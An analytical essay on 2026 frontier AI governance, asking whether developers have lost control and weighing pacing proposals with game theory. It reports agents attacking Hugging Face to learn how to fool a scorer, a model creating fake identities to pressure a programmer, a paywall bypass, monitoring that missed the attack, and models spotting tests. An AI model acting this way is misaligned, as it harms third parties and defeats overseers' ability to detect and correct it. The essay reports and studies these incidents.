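# Who Governs Frontier AI: Expert and Public Reactions to Claims That Developers Have Lost Control

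## The events of 2026 that raised the question

Frontier AI is the most capable general-purpose AI at a given time, together with the work of building it. Frontier models learn from enormous quantities of text and other data, and a single model can write, code, reason through problems and hold conversations. Because a model learns its behavior in training rather than having it written by hand, its developer runs tests to find out what it does. In the summer of 2026, some of those tests went badly enough that researchers, executives and politicians began asking publicly whether developers still controlled what they were building.

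Few companies do this work. OpenAI makes ChatGPT and the GPT models. Anthropic makes the Claude models. Its founders quit OpenAI in 2021 to start it, and it has since pitched itself as the more safety-minded company, as Huamani (2026) notes in *Anthropic researcher's resignation sends warning about the dangers of AI development*. Google DeepMind is Google's AI laboratory, and Meta is the parent company of Facebook. Elon Musk's xAI, now part of SpaceX, competes with them, as do several Chinese companies. These developers are competing businesses, though journalists often call them "frontier labs", which can make them sound like university departments. By early September, OpenAI and Anthropic were both reportedly preparing trillion-dollar stock market listings, according to Nolan (2026) in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks*.

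An AI agent is a model that carries out a task over many steps, using tools such as a browser or a command line. An agent takes actions itself, whereas a chatbot's bad answer has no effect until a person acts on it. A developer can also run hundreds of agents at once.

Developers train models for this kind of work largely by reinforcement learning. The model tries things, a scoring program rewards the attempts that succeed, and the rewarded behavior becomes more common. If a model can collect the reward in a way its trainers did not intend, such as cheating on the test, training can strengthen the cheating. Researchers call this reward hacking, and it is one of the standard problems of alignment. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) defines alignment as the work of "making AI systems behave as intended and responsive to human oversight". A model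 can be very good at its tasks and still badly aligned, and the better it is at them, the more harm the bad alignment can do.

A safety evaluation tests what potentially dangerous things a model can do, or how it behaves when it has a chance to misbehave. Developers run many of these tests on their own models. Outside bodies, including METR (an independent evaluation group) and the UK government's AI Security Institute, run others. To find the upper limit of a model's hacking ability, the developer switches off some of the public version's safeguards and relies instead on a sandbox, a computing environment with little or no connection to the outside world. The model being tested may therefore be more dangerous than the public version. OpenAI was running a test of this kind in July.

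### The July incident

In July 2026, about 1,200 of OpenAI's agents were communicating with one another during a test, and about 700 of them attacked the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. Nobody at OpenAI had told them to do so. The figures come from Greenblatt (2026), a researcher at the safety organization Redwood Research who helped investigate the incident from outside.

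The timeline is embarrassing for OpenAI. The core of the attack began on July 8 and peaked between July 11 and July 13, according to Forlini (2026) in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*. Hugging Face announced on July 16 that an AI agent had broken in. The next day, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intruder had affected OpenAI's data. An internal monitoring tool at OpenAI raised an alert on July 19, staff found evidence on July 20 that the agents were OpenAI's own, and the company said so publicly on July 21. In that first statement, OpenAI (2026) also said that its security team had discovered the activity internally. That may be true of activity on OpenAI's own network, but according to the later timeline, the alert came three days after Hugging Face's announcement.

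The incident did little harm. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in September that it had hurt no one and done minimal economic damage. OpenAI nonetheless called it unprecedented and then, in August, a "warning shot", as quoted in Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026). People were alarmed that a large number of agents had worked together for days toward something no human had asked for, without OpenAI noticing.

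OpenAI first reported that the agents were after the answers to the test. The outside investigators later told Forlini that the agents could already produce answers and attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the automatic scorer worked, so that they could fool it. Nolan reported that Redwood Research described the behavior as a misaligned pursuit of scores, not a longer-term scheme by the model. The evidence therefore points to reward hacking on a very large scale, although some of the more excited commentary took it as a plan by machines to escape human rule. It is debatable how reassuring this distinction is, since Hugging Face suffered the same break-in either way.

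About a week after OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic disclosed that its own models had also gained unauthorized access to real computer systems during testing, in one case during an evaluation by the UK AI Security Institute. Meta reported something similar within the following month. Anthropic's incidents are usually described as "less severe", a description that comes from Amodei, an interested party. Anthropic said it would have METR review the incidents.

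### Pauses, a resignation and calls to slow down

On July 28, a week after OpenAI's admission, more than 1,200 employees of frontier developers published a joint statement titled "Pacing the Frontier". The signatories urged the US government to support an international effort to build the tools needed to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development", as quoted in MLex's *Frontier US AI employees call for 'pacing' of development* (2026). Pacing means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. "Automated" refers to recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do a growing share of the work of building more capable AI systems.

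Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the signatories worked at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta and included senior executives. Amodei signed, as did Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist. Anthropic and OpenAI themselves endorsed the letter within hours, so it was never quite a staff revolt against management, although some coverage suggested one. A week later it had more than 1,300 signatures, and Gottheimer (2026), a member of Congress, cited both the letter and the summer's break-ins in *STATEMENT* as grounds for mandatory rules.

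OpenAI announced on August 18 that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. It cited the Hugging Face incident and preliminary evidence that an unreleased model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability under OpenAI's own safety rules. According to Fortune (2026), OpenAI presented its new procedures as a way to avoid losing control of its models during training, which is close to conceding that it could. Around the start of September, Anthropic announced that it had paused training of unreleased models for several weeks.

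The full reports on the July incident came out on August 26, between those two announcements. OpenAI published 37 pages. METR and Redwood Research published 91, based on six days that three researchers spent on OpenAI's premises at the company's invitation (METR, *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, 2026). Until then, the public had heard of only one or two agents. The outside investigators put the number at 700. OpenAI confirmed that figure to reporters but left it out of its own report, which gave a fair account of the causes but a poor idea of the scale. Forlini also noted that OpenAI had not released the instructions it gave the agents.

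On September 8 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and Anthropic combined, announced on X that he was leaving Anthropic. He accused both companies of racing toward self-improving superintelligence (AI far beyond human ability) and gambling with people's lives. His post had more than 115 million views by the next day, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026). He told Axios that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety to outlast its competitors, but he feared what the pressure to race would do later.

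The companies' own language was changing in the same week. On September 9, Lehane (2026), OpenAI's chief global affairs officer, called for mandatory national safety requirements in *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*. Three days later, Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He wrote that AI's growing part in building the next generation of AI and the Hugging Face incident had convinced him that pacing was necessary. He worried that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents, no better aligned than the one in July, could take over the entire internet. His plan had three steps, starting with evaluators inside each company, then coordination among developers in democratic countries, and finally coordination with authoritarian governments. Anthropic immediately committed to the evaluators, and OpenAI made the same commitment.

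Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, also endorsed a slowdown on September 12, as Berkowitz (2026) reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. NPR's *Anthropic and OpenAI CEOs call for AI development to slow down* (2026) reported the same day that OpenAI would delay its stock market listing. Altman said progress would still be rapid, but slower than it could otherwise be. Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, opposed a coordinated slowdown, according to ABC News' *Divisions emerge in the tech industry* (2026), which also describes other technology leaders as bristling at the suggestion that their companies could not ensure safety on their own.

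### The White House accord and the November disputes

On September 29, President Donald Trump met the industry's leaders at the White House and signed a voluntary accord with them. The signatories included Amodei, Zuckerberg, Musk, Google's Sundar Pichai, Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. The companies promised internal controls, an independent external auditor to check whether the controls worked, and a board committee at each company to read the auditors' reports, according to Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reported that Trump also planned a board of about ten people to oversee AI safety.

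Trump called the accord "morally binding". It is not legally binding, though the text left open the possibility of turning its steps into law later. The accord does not seem to answer the July signatories' request for help with slowing down, since none of the promises that Rugaber and colleagues list concerns speed. Amodei, standing among the people who had just signed, told reporters that the way to address the risks was "still under discussion".

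By November the argument had widened to whether humans should give up control to AI. On November 25, Axios's *Scoop: AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* reported that some Anthropic employees believe humanity will hand decisions over to superintelligent AI, and in many cases should. Altman and Meta's AI chief, Alexandr Wang, each said publicly that humans should stay in charge. *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI* (Newsweek, 2026) reported that Amodei rejected as "absurd" the idea that he favored giving up human free will, but Axios stood by its story.

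Five days later Altman and Brockman proposed that developers agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability, each to stay in place until a developer could show adequate safeguards. The Next Web described the plan in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (2026). Jared Kaplan replied on December 4 in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He is a co-founder of Anthropic, which along with OpenAI had done the most to call for a slowdown. Kaplan offered to collaborate but argued that OpenAI's suggested measure was easy to game.

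People on every side of these disputes tend to confuse the question of who knows how large the danger is with the question of who may decide what to do about it. Developers have the models, the records and the staff to assess the danger, but OpenAI still went about a week without knowing what its own agents had done, and the public learned the scale of it from three visitors. Better knowledge of the danger would not settle who may decide. Even if Amodei is exactly right about what a swarm of agents could do within a year, that would not entitle him, Altman, or a president with a voluntary accord to choose how much of that risk everyone else should bear.

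## What it means to say developers have lost control

Safety researchers use "loss of control" narrowly, for a situation in which people cannot direct, correct or stop an AI system. Many of those who said in 2026 that AI was out of control meant something else. Some meant that agents disobey. Others meant that AI now speeds up AI research so much that the researchers can no longer follow it, that competition means no single company can set the pace, or that investors and governments make the real decisions. Any of these claims could be true while the others are false, so each needs its own evidence.

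| Claim | What would show it true | What would show it false |
|---|---|---|
| A system acts against its developer's instructions | Records of a model doing what its developer forbade or never asked for. Loss of control in the strict sense also needs a failure to stop or correct it | Developers notice such behavior quickly, stop it, and train it away for good |
| AI-driven research outruns the developer's understanding | AI speeds up research while staff get worse at predicting and checking what new models do | The speed comes from somewhere else, or prediction and checking keep up with it |
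| Competition sets the pace, so no developer can choose it | Developers that try to slow down alone fall behind so badly that they have to give up the attempt | A developer slows down alone and stays at the frontier |
| Someone else makes the decisions | A government, an army or investors overrule a developer on what it builds or releases | A developer refuses such a demand and gets its way |

People often make the last two claims together, but they are hard to reconcile. If investors are pushing a developer to go faster, then somebody is choosing the pace. OpenAI and Anthropic also both paused some training over the summer, which counts against the strongest version of the claim about competition. However, a pause of a few weeks is weak evidence of how far a year-long pause would set a developer back.

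### Agents that disobey

The July attack on Hugging Face shows that agents sometimes do things their developer does not want. It is less clear whether the agents in that attack broke an explicit instruction, because OpenAI did not publish their instructions.

The page carrying Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) summarizes two other cases that Anthropic has acknowledged. During a test by the UK AI Security Institute, Claude Mythos 5 created fake identities to pressure a real programmer into approving malicious code. The institute found no evidence of real-world harm. In an internal statistics project, Claude got around a paywall to fetch vote counts from Georgia, which nobody had asked it to do. Anthropic said that Claude had touched no individual voter records.

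None of this shows that people tried to stop a model and failed. In July, OpenAI did not know for about a week that the agents were its own, so it did not know that it needed to shut them down. One could call that week a temporary loss of control or a failure of monitoring, but the difference is only in wording, since the remedy is the same. METR and Redwood Research later spent three weeks probing the system that OpenAI had used up to July 21 to monitor its internal agents, and found vulnerabilities. OpenAI says it has patched the ones that affected its working systems, but according to Bot Mutiny, METR has not verified this.

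It is becoming harder to judge newer models by how well they behave in tests. In a November 2026 study in METR's *Notes*, a collection of its less polished research, Uzay Girit, Kaivu Hariharan and Leni Shor had AI agents examine 19 tests of alignment and 36 tests of ability. They found that recent models are increasingly able to tell the two kinds apart, often because the setting looks fake or the task looks like a trap. A model that can recognize a test of its conduct may behave well only during the test. Anthropic has warned investors in a stock market filing that it "may deploy models whose behavior we cannot adequately verify" (quoted in Kornbluh 2026, *Democracy needs a faster way to control AI*). Companies list everything that might conceivably go wrong in such filings, so the warning is not an admission that this has happened, but it is consistent with what testers are finding.

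So the claim that systems act against their developers' wishes is true, and the claim that developers cannot stop them lacks evidence so far.

### Research that moves faster than understanding

Amodei wrote in September that recursive self-improvement was starting to happen across the industry. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* says of recursive self-improvement, "We are not there yet." The statements are compatible because Amodei meant AI's growing share of the work of developing AI, while his company used the term for the end point, an AI system that designs and develops its own successor with no human help. The 2026 measurements are of AI's growing share.

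Anthropic's most quoted figures are about code. Claude writes over 80% of the code that goes into the company's products and systems, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*, and Anthropic reports that its engineers ship eight times as much code per quarter as they did on average from 2021 to 2025. But research also involves choosing what to try, waiting for experiments and interpreting the results, so a company could write eight times as much code and learn very little more.

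Thomas Kwa, a researcher at METR, nonetheless concluded from the figure that coding agents alone plausibly more than double what an individual researcher gets done (METR, 2026). Suppose that coding and the rest of research had to go together in fixed proportions, and that each used to take half of a researcher's time. Even if coding became instant, the researcher could at most double the time spent on everything else, so useful code could at most double too. An eightfold rise in code means that the proportions are looser than that, unless much of the extra code is wasted. In Kwa's analysis, either AI has made coding at least 23 times faster and other work is now the main constraint, or the speedup is smaller but extra code is worth a lot. Others at METR disagree with his assumptions, and when he posted the argument, Claude had checked the mathematics but no human other than Kwa had.

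Developers also ask their staff how much AI helps. In February, Anthropic's researchers gave a median estimate that Claude Opus 4.6 made them 2x as productive, and for the later Mythos model the average answer was 4x. Benjamin Todd, in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, doubted these numbers because METR had found that software engineers greatly overestimate how much AI speeds them up. Greenblatt, the Redwood researcher who investigated the July incident, estimated the true gain at about 1.6x. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* asked Anthropic for basic details, such as what the question was and how long people spent answering it.

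These doubts are well founded. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February risk report and judged that the staff survey provided little evidence about the level of risk, because the sample was small, the answer options were crude, and Anthropic had counted a missing response as a "no". People are also better at noticing that a task went quickly than that it was not worth doing. In METR's own survey, published in May (METR, 2026), the median participant reported working three times as fast with AI, but the median estimates of how much more valuable the work had become ranged only from 1.4x to 2x.

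#### METR's measurement at Anthropic

The best evidence comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff working at Anthropic from August 12 to October 29. They held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on test scores, computing power, headcount and AI use to find out whether the company's models were improving faster than before and how much of any change was due to AI.

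For the first question, they used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many tests into a single scale. Scores have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models lowered the figure to 1.4. METR's overall judgement was "around twice", and Bot Mutiny reports that METR would not have been surprised by 1.3 or 3.

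People outside a developer cannot measure its current pace well from its product launches, because these leave out unreleased models. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, notes that the public models alone could be read as showing a single jump, with Mythos, and otherwise no change of pace. That reading no longer holds when Anthropic's internal models are added to the chart.

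The answer to the second question is less certain. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026), an Associated Press article, reported that METR was confident the acceleration did not come from faster growth in the computing power used for training. METR guessed that AI accounted for most of the current speedup, perhaps 80%, although other factors had probably helped it begin in late 2025. Readers cannot check this guess because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic gave the plausible but convenient reason that the information could speed up other developers.

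METR's evidence has other limits. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) notes that METR studied one company and relied on records and interviews without trying out the unreleased models. The index also covers well-specified tasks that a program can grade. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, analyzed public results and found acceleration on three measures concentrated in programming and mathematics. Those subjects suit reinforcement learning because their answers are easy to check automatically. Progress on messier work may not have sped up nearly as much.

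Even so, a doubling would be a bigger change than it sounds, as Ajeya Cotra (2026) explained in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. She works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity and had not seen the unredacted report. A model's capability depends on how much computing power goes into training it and how efficiently the developer's algorithms use that power. If computing power grows no faster than before, better algorithms have to supply all of the extra progress. If the two contributed equally in the past, algorithms would now have to improve three times as fast to double the overall rate of progress. Cotra allows for a range of 2x to 3x.

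Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' labor and computing power for experiments. Cotra assumes that the two matter equally and combines them using a standard economic formula called Cobb-Douglas. If experimental computing power stays fixed, research output then grows with the square root of labor, so doubling output takes four times the labor and tripling it takes nine times. Because researchers make the easy discoveries first, the labor required rises over time. She estimates that it is about 10x today, as if each researcher had ten days for every calendar day.

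Cotra observes that this is close to the 12x that Anthropic staff informally report. The match is weak evidence, because such self-reports have been unreliable and a different formula would give a different number. But her reasoning also matters if the sceptics are right, because a 1.6x gain in labor would raise overall progress by far less than 1.6x. Greenblatt's earlier estimate therefore cannot explain a doubling that is mostly due to AI. Either AI's help grew a lot during the year, or METR has credited AI with too much of the doubling.

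#### Speed and understanding

A developer could move twice as fast and still understand its models as well as before. Showing that research has outrun understanding therefore requires measuring understanding too, which hardly anyone does. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes tracking how much AI research AI itself performs, how well people oversee the actions of agents, and how the company divides its computing power. Oversight of agents is the most relevant to the claim. A single measurement of it is a start, but only repeated measurements over time could show whether oversight is keeping up.

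Some of the evidence is worrying. Brinsa recounts that Anthropic's public risk report in August acknowledged a significant speedup from AI but denied that it had reached a doubling. Anthropic had set a doubling as its early-warning line. The private version of the report put the central estimate just below two and called it plausible that the true figure was higher. METR calculated 1.97, trivially below the line, from one of the company's own indicators. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of mid-July was low, but said that Anthropic had plausibly crossed the line already. Cotra interprets METR's findings as showing that it has now done so. Anthropic's stock market filing in early November said that crossing the line might happen "imminently".

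Outsiders' predictions were no more accurate. Mowshowitz notes that Greenblatt had expected a speedup of only 1.15x to 1.3x this year. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, report that the abilities most relevant to AI research are also getting harder to measure. OpenAI's proposed measure for pacing tracks how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, points out that this misses what reinforcement learning adds later, such as skill at writing code and solving science problems.

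But people still do the most important work. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training on its own, though Anthropic's researchers described "signs of life". METR also saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration, but Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, and not seeing an obstacle is weak evidence that acceleration will continue. Cotra and Mowshowitz both say that a naive extrapolation points to a drastic change within about a year. They are right to call it naive, because economists have not settled whether each improvement makes the next one easier by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding new ideas.

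The acceleration at Anthropic is probably real, and AI is probably the main cause. It is plausible but unproven that the acceleration has already outpaced the company's understanding. If it had, late estimates, tests that are no longer useful and surprised experts would be among the signs, much like those described above.

### A company that could stop but will not

Suppose a company has an off switch that shuts down every model it runs whenever an employee presses it. Its leaders have come to think their work is dangerous, but they expect rivals to overtake them within months if they stop, so nobody ever presses the switch. Has this company lost control?

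A frontier AI developer has not lost control of its models, because it can still shut them down, though this doesn't show that it understands them. It cannot control the pace of the whole field, because its rivals would continue without it. Its leaders can therefore truthfully say that they cannot stop AI. When they say that they cannot stop their own company, they mean that they are unwilling to accept the consequences of stopping.

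A serious enough threat can excuse someone's actions. Few people would blame a cashier who opens the safe at gunpoint. Losing a market lead is a much milder threat, and in this case most of the danger falls on people outside the company. Company leaders can better defend themselves by arguing that their rivals are more careless and that the world would be worse off if the careful company dropped out. They may be right, but anyone who gives this as a reason for continuing concedes that they had a choice.

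The distinction affects what a law could achieve. Kornbluh, who writes about AI accountability, describes a proposal by Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran to make the largest developers keep a working off switch for their most powerful models, which the imaginary company already does. An expert report commissioned by California's governor, Gavin Newsom, goes further and proposes letting the state order a shutdown, so that the decision no longer rests only with people who fear being overtaken. Kornbluh also quotes Alexandr Wang of Meta, who finds it hard to imagine humanity keeping control over "fully unconstrained recursive self-improvement". But Meta could constrain its own work now, although in September its chief executive opposed a coordinated slowdown.

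### The argument that nobody is in control

Ben Rhodes, a former deputy national security adviser to President Barack Obama, thinks powerful people have found the idea of lost control useful. In *Is Anyone in Control of AI?*, Rhodes (2026) writes that company leaders say only the government can slow them down, while the government says the market will determine the pace. Both say they could not stop anyway because of the race with China. He calls this powerlessness "an illusion" and lists measures people could take, such as requiring standard safety tests before a release, making companies report worrying incidents, and banning some uses.

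The idea that a technology can be beyond anyone's control is much older than AI. The political theorist Langdon Winner traced it through modern political thought in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He took the idea seriously but did not believe that machines literally have a will of their own. He argued that societies adopt technologies whose combined effects nobody planned, then rearrange themselves to keep those technologies running. He used the term "reverse adaptation" for people adjusting their goals to suit the means they have. In his reading of *Frankenstein*, Victor Frankenstein's great failing was to bring a creature to life and then abandon it, leaving it with no place in the world. On that view, a technology can escape control because its makers stopped directing it, and they remain responsible for that.

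In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) wrote in November that how dangerous AI turns out to be depends largely on what its builders, and the societies governing it, choose to do. He said he had never accepted that building AI was a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of catastrophe. This is hard to reconcile with any claim that developers have no control. Yet Rhodes names Amodei as someone who keeps warning people "without changing course", as if he could not control the company he built.

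That is a little unfair, since Anthropic had paused some training and agreed to admit outside evaluators before Rhodes wrote. But Amodei's essay contains something like Winner's reverse adaptation. Anthropic's strategy is to set an example that other companies will copy. Amodei admits that this works better if Anthropic is in the lead, and that being in the lead speeds up the whole field. So a company founded to make AI safer has a lasting reason to stay ahead. Amodei also calls stopping AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". Stopping may well be infeasible for the world, but it cannot be infeasible for Anthropic, because he adds that the company would stop if it ever came to believe that AI could not be built safely.

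Rhodes's argument also has a weak point. He wants regulation, concedes that it requires a US government whose president opposes it, and then falls back on asking the companies to agree on a pause. This comes close to joining the circle he complains about. But he does show that each party controls part of the outcome, and that the limits of its power do not excuse it from using the power it has. Even someone very pessimistic can accept this. Mowshowitz thinks self-improvement at the current pace would probably kill everyone, yet he writes that "the labs could choose to stop". Amodei now wants legal speed limits on self-improvement, which assumes that someone can control the pace.

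## Whether one company or country can slow down alone

Anthropic has tried slowing down a little by itself. On November 30 it promised to wait 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using that model for research on making future models more capable. It also delayed pretraining its next model, the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text, by at least six weeks, from November to January, as Parekh (2026) notes in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0', a Speed Limit on AI Building AI*. Amodei wants a law that would make all frontier developers wait 60 to 90 days, four to six times as long as the 14 days Anthropic promised.

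The mathematician Olle Häggström compared Amodei's September plan to slowing a car from 90 to 50 kilometers an hour in thick fog near the Grand Canyon. After reading about the 14-day wait for each new model, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, changed the 50 kilometers an hour to 85. The waits would add up to 12 weeks if there were six more generations of Claude between the start of runaway self-improvement and a critical level of capability, an assumption he considers optimistic. Amodei presents the wait as an experiment and a small first step. But he also thinks a swarm of agents could take over the internet within a year, and two weeks per model is a very small response to that.

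### The race argument

The usual argument for not doing more concerns rivals. A developer that slows down loses some or all of its lead, because its rivals will not slow down to match. If a less careful rival takes the lead, everyone is less safe than before, so no careful developer should slow down alone. The standard argument about China is the same, with countries in place of developers.

Slowing down does put a developer at some disadvantage. Altman and Brockman wrote that a second pause at OpenAI, in September, came "at a real competitive cost", according to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026). But the disadvantage depends on the size of the lead and the length of the delay, and a developer that is six months ahead and waits six weeks is still ahead. Investors didn't seem to mind Anthropic's delay, since its shares rose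 about 8% in early trading on the news, as Parekh reports. One morning of trading is weak evidence, though, and investors may simply have hoped that a law would soon slow Anthropic's rivals too.

The evidence on whether rivals follow is mixed. Altman endorsed Amodei's call within hours, and Musk replied, "Dario is right." According to Trent's *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* (2026), Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, also agreed. Zuckerberg would not endorse a slowdown. Six days before Amodei's call, Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, had written that no developer had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer, and that he hoped voluntary slowdowns would become common. The Next Web's *OpenAI's chief scientist says no lab should keep scaling at maximum speed* points out that his essay appeared three days after OpenAI released GPT-6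 Astra. Endorsing a slowdown is easier than carrying one out, so the pauses in training that OpenAI announced in August and Anthropic announced around the start of September are better evidence than their leaders' statements.

Amodei thinks a leading company can get others to follow its example. He wrote in November that he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. He says that after a few recruits have done so, those companies almost always take more interest in the practice. Such influence is plausible for practices that take little effort, such as publishing a risk analysis, but less plausible for slowing down, which requires a rival to give up much more. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, adds that a company racing to stay in front also pushes the others to race. He notes that Amodei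 concedes a company can set an example from second place.

Katja Grace, of the research group AI Impacts, doubts that coordination is as hard as people assume. In *An easy coordination problem?*, Grace (2026) asks what makes it difficult in practice, given that four of the people who seem to be giving in to the arms race also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. This is a good question for the heads of a few American companies, who can talk to one another whenever they like, but it is harder to apply to two governments that distrust each other.

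The claim about less careful rivals has a different weakness. Every developer can make it, but they cannot all be more careful than whichever company would overtake them. Dave Karpf, who has spent years dissecting technology executives' manifestos, objects to letting Amodei judge who is more careful. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) points out that Amodei's company is currently winning the race and has been boasting of a $30 trillion market. Trent is harsher and writes that slowing the frontier "functions like a moat". They have a point, since a slowdown that binds everybody would tend to keep the leader ahead. That is a reason not to let the leader write the rules, but it does little to show that the current speed is safe.

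The race argument's conclusion is broader than its premises support. Even if all the premises are true, they count only against a long slowdown that a developer keeps up whatever its rivals do. They don't count against a delay shorter than the developer's lead, or a promise to slow down if its rivals will too. A developer that cites the race argument but has never made such a promise is using the argument as an excuse.

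### Two games

Whether a conditional promise could work depends on what each side wants. Game theory, the mathematics of decisions that depend on other people's decisions, describes this dependence exactly. Suppose developers A and B must each choose to pace or to race without knowing the other's choice. The payoffs below combine everything a developer cares about, including profit and survival. Higher numbers are better, and A's payoff comes first in each cell. The numbers are illustrative, and nobody has measured the real ones.

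The first game is a prisoner's dilemma.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| **A races** | 4, 0 | 1, 1 |

If B paces, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by pacing. If B races, A gets 1 by racing and 0 by pacing. Racing always gives A one more point, so A does not need to guess what B will do. B reasons the same way, so both race and each gets 1, when both could have had 3.

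Game theorists call the second game a stag hunt.

| | B paces | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A paces** | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| **A races** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Now A's best choice depends on B's. If B paces with probability *p*, A's expected payoff is 4*p* from pacing and 3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p* from racing. Pacing has the higher expected payoff when *p* is above 2/3. If each developer thinks the other is more than 2/3 likely to pace, both pace, and neither has a reason to change. But if each thinks the other is as likely to race as to pace, both race, although both would do better if both paced.

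In *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI* (2026), the political scientist Hélène Landemore and Audrey Tang, Taiwan's cyber ambassador, say they believe that frontier AI is a stag hunt, a situation named after a parable by Jean-Jacques Rousseau. Hunters can bring down a stag only if everyone stays at their post. Any of them can leave to catch a hare, a smaller but certain meal, but then the stag escapes. Every hunter prefers the stag and chases the hare only after losing trust in the others. Landemore and Tang compare the stag to a shared slowdown long enough to make AI safe, and the hare to a temporary lead. They think the slowdown is worth more even to the leader, because racing might ruin everyone.

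The two games call for different remedies. In a stag hunt, the players lack assurance about each other. If an outsider confirms that B is pacing, A's estimate of *p* rises, and once it exceeds 2/3, A does best to pace too. Verification can also reduce A's loss if it paces while B races. If inspectors would catch B racing soon enough for A to speed up again, A's payoff from pacing alone might rise from 0 to 1. A's expected payoff from pacing would then be 4*p* + (1 − *p*), and *p* would only have to exceed 1/2. Landemore and Tang therefore argue that a slowdown needs verification and a witness whom all sides believe, rather than a single world authority to force everyone into it. They propose a global citizens' assembly as the witness.

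In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, verification alone doesn't help if the developers play only once, because a developer that knows its rival is pacing still does better by racing. Verification helps only if they play repeatedly and can punish each other. Suppose each developer paces until the other races, then always races. A developer that races first gains one point now and loses two points in every later round. If it values each round at a fraction *w* of the one before, the later losses add up to 2*w*/(1 − *w*), which at least cancels the gain if *w* is 1/3 or more. That condition is not demanding, but the calculation assumes that developers discover cheating promptly and that there will be a next round. A developer that expects self-improvement to give the winner a permanent lead may think there won't be a next round.

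Which game a developer is in depends on whether it would be better off racing alone than slowing down together with the others, so different developers may well be in different games. For someone who believes what Amodei says about the danger, racing alone is not better, and Landemore and Tang are right. An executive who thinks the danger is small and the prize enormous is in a prisoner's dilemma, or may see nothing wrong with racing at all. Showing that executive that the others are slowing down would not help, but evidence about the danger might.

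More players also make a stag hunt harder. If A has four rivals, each independently 90% likely to pace, the chance that all four do so is about 66%, just under the threshold in the example. Zuckerberg's dissent therefore matters, although less than it would in Rousseau's version, where one hunter leaving ruins the hunt for everyone. A developer some way behind the frontier can race for a while before it threatens the leaders.

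### Amodei's three steps

Amodei's September plan fits the stag hunt quite well, though he did not describe it that way. In the first step, each developer permanently embeds outside evaluators in the company and gives them access like an employee's. Amodei calls this the key step for verifying any promise to slow down, and he cites bank supervisors who sometimes work alongside a bank's staff. This first step is the only one a company can take alone. In the second step, developers in democratic countries agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. The third step extends this coordination to authoritarian governments. The steps can overlap, and Amodei expects some to be much harder than others.

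Under his plan, companies would take enough time to align and safeguard each model, and outside evaluators would confirm that they had. He thinks a pause would have made little sense in 2023, when people first proposed one, because the models of the time were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment. He compares studying alignment on those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Today's models can deceive, cheat and carry out cyberattacks, so researchers now have something to study, and he believes even one or two extra years could greatly reduce the risk. He gives no calculation for this, but he is right that the value of a delay depends on what developers do with it, and the simple games above leave that out.

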